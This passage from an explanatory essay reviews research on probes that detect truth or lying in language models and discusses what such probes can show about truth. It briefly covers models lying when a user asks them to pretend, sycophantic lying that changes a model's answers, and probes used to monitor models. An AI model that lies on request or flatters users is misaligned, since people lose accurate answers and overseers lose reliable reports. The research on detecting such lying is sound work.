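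In the other test, which they call expectation-inverted lying, the user asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The AUROC was again about 0.55, but it has a different meaning here because Ying and colleagues count a *true* statement as the lie when the user has asked for falsehoods. A probe that tracked literal truth perfectly would rank every pair backwards and score 0. A score near 0.5 means that the probes' totals hardly depended on literal truth once the user had asked the model to pretend. A probe trained on this set and tested on the five ordinary types scored 0.28, as expected if it had partly learned to give false statements higher totals.

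A probe trained on all the sets together did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists and that training on one type of statement fails to find it. But this probe has to give high scores to true statements in ordinary settings and to false ones when the user has asked for lies, so it seems to detect something like honesty in context rather than truth.

They also found directions that work for only one type. After repeatedly locating a general direction and removing it from the activations until little general information remained, they could still find directions that separated true from false in one subject but were close to useless in the others. They call their hypothesis a spectrum because the same model contains directions of different generality.

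A direction might predict truth without affecting what the model writes. To test this, Ying and colleagues changed the internal values of Llama-3.1-8B along each direction while it processed 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they divided the probability the model assigned to the correct answer by the probability it assigned to a wrong answer of the same kind. On average, the subject-specific directions raised this ratio by about 5% (an increase of 0.05 in its logarithm), and the general direction lowered it by about 7% (a decrease of 0.07).

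These effects are small, and most of the gain came on questions where the model already favoured the correct answer. Ying and colleagues point out that all the questions were factual, which gave an advantage to directions found in factual statements. They suggest that a general direction may be a blend of specific ones, good enough for monitoring a model but not for steering it.

### Claims with a third status

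Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, are less optimistic about transfer. They tested 16 open models on claims about cities, medicines and word meanings, including some about things they had made up, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Probes that allow only "true" and "false" carried over poorly from one subject to another, and often confidently labelled claims about the made-up cities true or false. In some settings they did worse than asking the model directly.

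The results probably differ from those of Ying and colleagues partly because the statements were different. Ying and colleagues had a language model generate facts and told it to keep the empirical ones basic and widely known. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used claims like "PR-104 is indicated for the treatment of tumors", which most people would have to look up. Their models were also smaller, at 3 to 14 billion parameters, and their scoring counted any verdict on a claim about a made-up city as an error. Both sets of results can be right, but the claims people want to test for truth are more like the one about PR-104 than the one about triangles.

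Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad then built a probe with separate detectors for "true", "false" and "neither", and it carried over better than the other probes. Its "true" and "false" directions scored 1.93 on a measure that gives 1 for a single line and 2 for two fully independent directions. If falsehood were just the opposite of truth inside a model, the two directions would lie on one line and score 1.

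This makes sense if the signals are about evidence. As with the coin that nobody looked at, a lack of support for a claim doesn't support its negation. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad define "neither" to mean that what the model has learned doesn't sufficiently support either the claim or its negation. So their third signal shows the state of the model's information, not that the claim has no truth value. Anyone with a good atlas can find out that Staakess doesn't exist, and Russell would then call the claim false.

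*Neither True nor False* (Nakshbandi, An and colleagues, 2026) tests seven open-weight models on claims that may lack a truth value. If a card shows five hearts and three are red, many linguists hold that "The hearts were red" and "The hearts weren't red" are each neither true nor false, and adults often judge them that way. "All the hearts were red", by contrast, is false. The test has 1,000 items, made from 100 such scenarios in ten versions each, and the models could answer "True", "False" or "Neither".

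The models were almost perfect on sentences with "all", but they answered "Neither" to both halves of the critical pair in only 5% of scenarios on average, and none did so in more than 15%. They judged the negated sentence false 84% of the time. Stating the rule in the prompt raised one model's rate of answering "Neither" to both from 1% to 56%. Llama-3.1-8B, however, went from calling both sentences false in 54% of scenarios to doing so in 99%.

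When the models explained their reasoning, they usually restated "the hearts were red" as "all the hearts were red", which they correctly called false. On the linguists' view, they missed the distinction between not being true and being false, which Dummett illustrated with the king of France. Most of the models did reject both sentences, so they would have looked competent on a test whose only answers were "true" and "not true". Nakshbandi and colleagues tested small models and studied their answers, not their activations. Still, an ordinary probe couldn't detect this distinction even if the model represented it, because almost any total the probe gives is above or below zero.

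### What someone believes and what is true

Checking "what Chen believes is true" takes two steps: finding out what Chen believes and checking whether that claim is true. In *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, Mirac Suzgun, James Zou and colleagues (2025) tested whether models keep these steps separate. A user might write "I believe that 8 is prime" and then ask, "Do I believe that 8 is prime?" The right answer is yes, even though 8 isn't prime.

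Researchers in a Stanford study put 13,000 questions to 24 models. NDTV's *Stanford study claims AI chatbots struggle to distinguish between beliefs and facts* reports that the accuracy of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, fell from 98.2% when the beliefs in the questions were true to 64.4% when they were false.

In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) repeated the test on ten open-weight models, including some from 2026, and varied the verb. With "I believe", the models were 28 percentage points more accurate on true claims than on false ones. With "I vaguely remember", the gap was 50 points. With "I seriously doubt", the models were 14 points more accurate on false claims.

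When asked what a user believed, the models seem to have tended to answer whether the claim was true instead. In about 43% of the reasoning that Nguyen and Salim examined, the model mainly checked the claim. When it did this with a false claim, it answered correctly about the user's belief only 25% of the time, compared with 76% otherwise. For verbs like "believe" and "think", telling the models not to check facts raised their accuracy on false beliefs from 48% to 81%, while telling them to check facts lowered it to 37%. So the models could report false beliefs correctly, but were less likely to when they checked the facts.

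This is the opposite of sycophantic lying, in which the user's opinion changes the model's answer about the world. Nguyen and Salim didn't test the leading closed models, which may do better. Larger models do seem better at a related task, predicting what story characters with false beliefs will do. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) cites *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), a study of 41 open-weight models in which the larger ones were more sensitive to what a character could know.

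### Where the labels come from

A probe learns from labels that somebody has to produce. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad took their labels from a geographical database, a database of medicines and a dictionary. People compiled these by surveying places, running clinical trials and studying how speakers use words. Ying and colleagues had a language model write true statements and false versions of them for four of their five types, then filtered both by hand. Their ethical labels come from an existing dataset and reflect which actions people generally recognise as wrong, so that is the most a probe trained on them can learn.

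Transfer between subjects does not remove this dependence. A probe trained only on geography uses no medical labels, but researchers know that it works in medicine only because they compared its outputs with medical labels. Disputed moral cases have no agreed labels to compare with, and a probe's success on undisputed cases is as weak a guide to its reliability on disputed ones as it would be for a human judge.

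Some researchers find truth directions without labels by looking for a signal that takes opposite values for a claim and its negation. A signal that tracks truth would pass this test, but so would one that tracks what most people believe, at least where nearly everyone has an opinion. To tell which of these a signal tracks, we need claims that most people get wrong, and another way of knowing that they are wrong.

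A probe also can't detect more than the model has learned. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad give the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo". A map shows that this is false, but if Bissau never appeared in a model's training data, a probe has nothing to find. No probe could detect whether Goldbach's conjecture is true unless the model had worked out the answer, and mathematicians would still want a proof.

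Probes can still reduce the number of claims people need to check. Suppose a model has produced 10,000 claims, 500 of them false, and a probe flags 95% of the false ones and 10% of the true ones. It flags 475 false claims and 950 true ones. People could then check those 1,425 claims by each subject's own method instead of checking all 10,000, and would miss only 25 of the false ones. To estimate the probe's error rates, people would have to check a sample of claims in the usual way, and that sample would have to include cases like flattery, where a probe's accuracy can fall sharply.

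### Does a shared direction show that truth is one property?

The transfer among the five types shouldn't be taken as evidence against truth pluralism, or the subject-specific directions as evidence for it, because a direction is a fact about how a model encodes sentences. If a model used different internal signals for even numbers written in digits and even numbers written in words, that wouldn't show that there are two kinds of evenness.

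A signal shared across subjects could also reflect something other than a shared property of being true. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed that models learn to recognise the kind of source that tends to be right. Reliable sources on different subjects may resemble each other, for instance by writing formally. In one experiment, training a model on truthful answers raised its share of truthful answers from 39% to 74% on questions unrelated to those in the training. They also trained small models on arithmetic written by imaginary authors. The models could extend an author's accuracy to new operations only when some authors were reliable across operations. If Joshi and colleagues are right, a general "truth" signal may be partly a judgement about what kind of source would make the claim, like trusting Chen's sealed envelope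 because of his record.

The fictional statements in Ying and colleagues' data make it even harder to draw a metaphysical conclusion from the results. Their probes group "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" with "Water boils at 100°C at sea level". But Frodo never existed, and many philosophers would say that the first sentence is true only in the story. A signal that covers both may track what a well-informed speaker would say when asked for a fact. Deflationists, Lynch and strong pluralists can all accept that such a signal exists, because they all agree that well-informed speakers make claims about numbers, jars, promises and hobbits.
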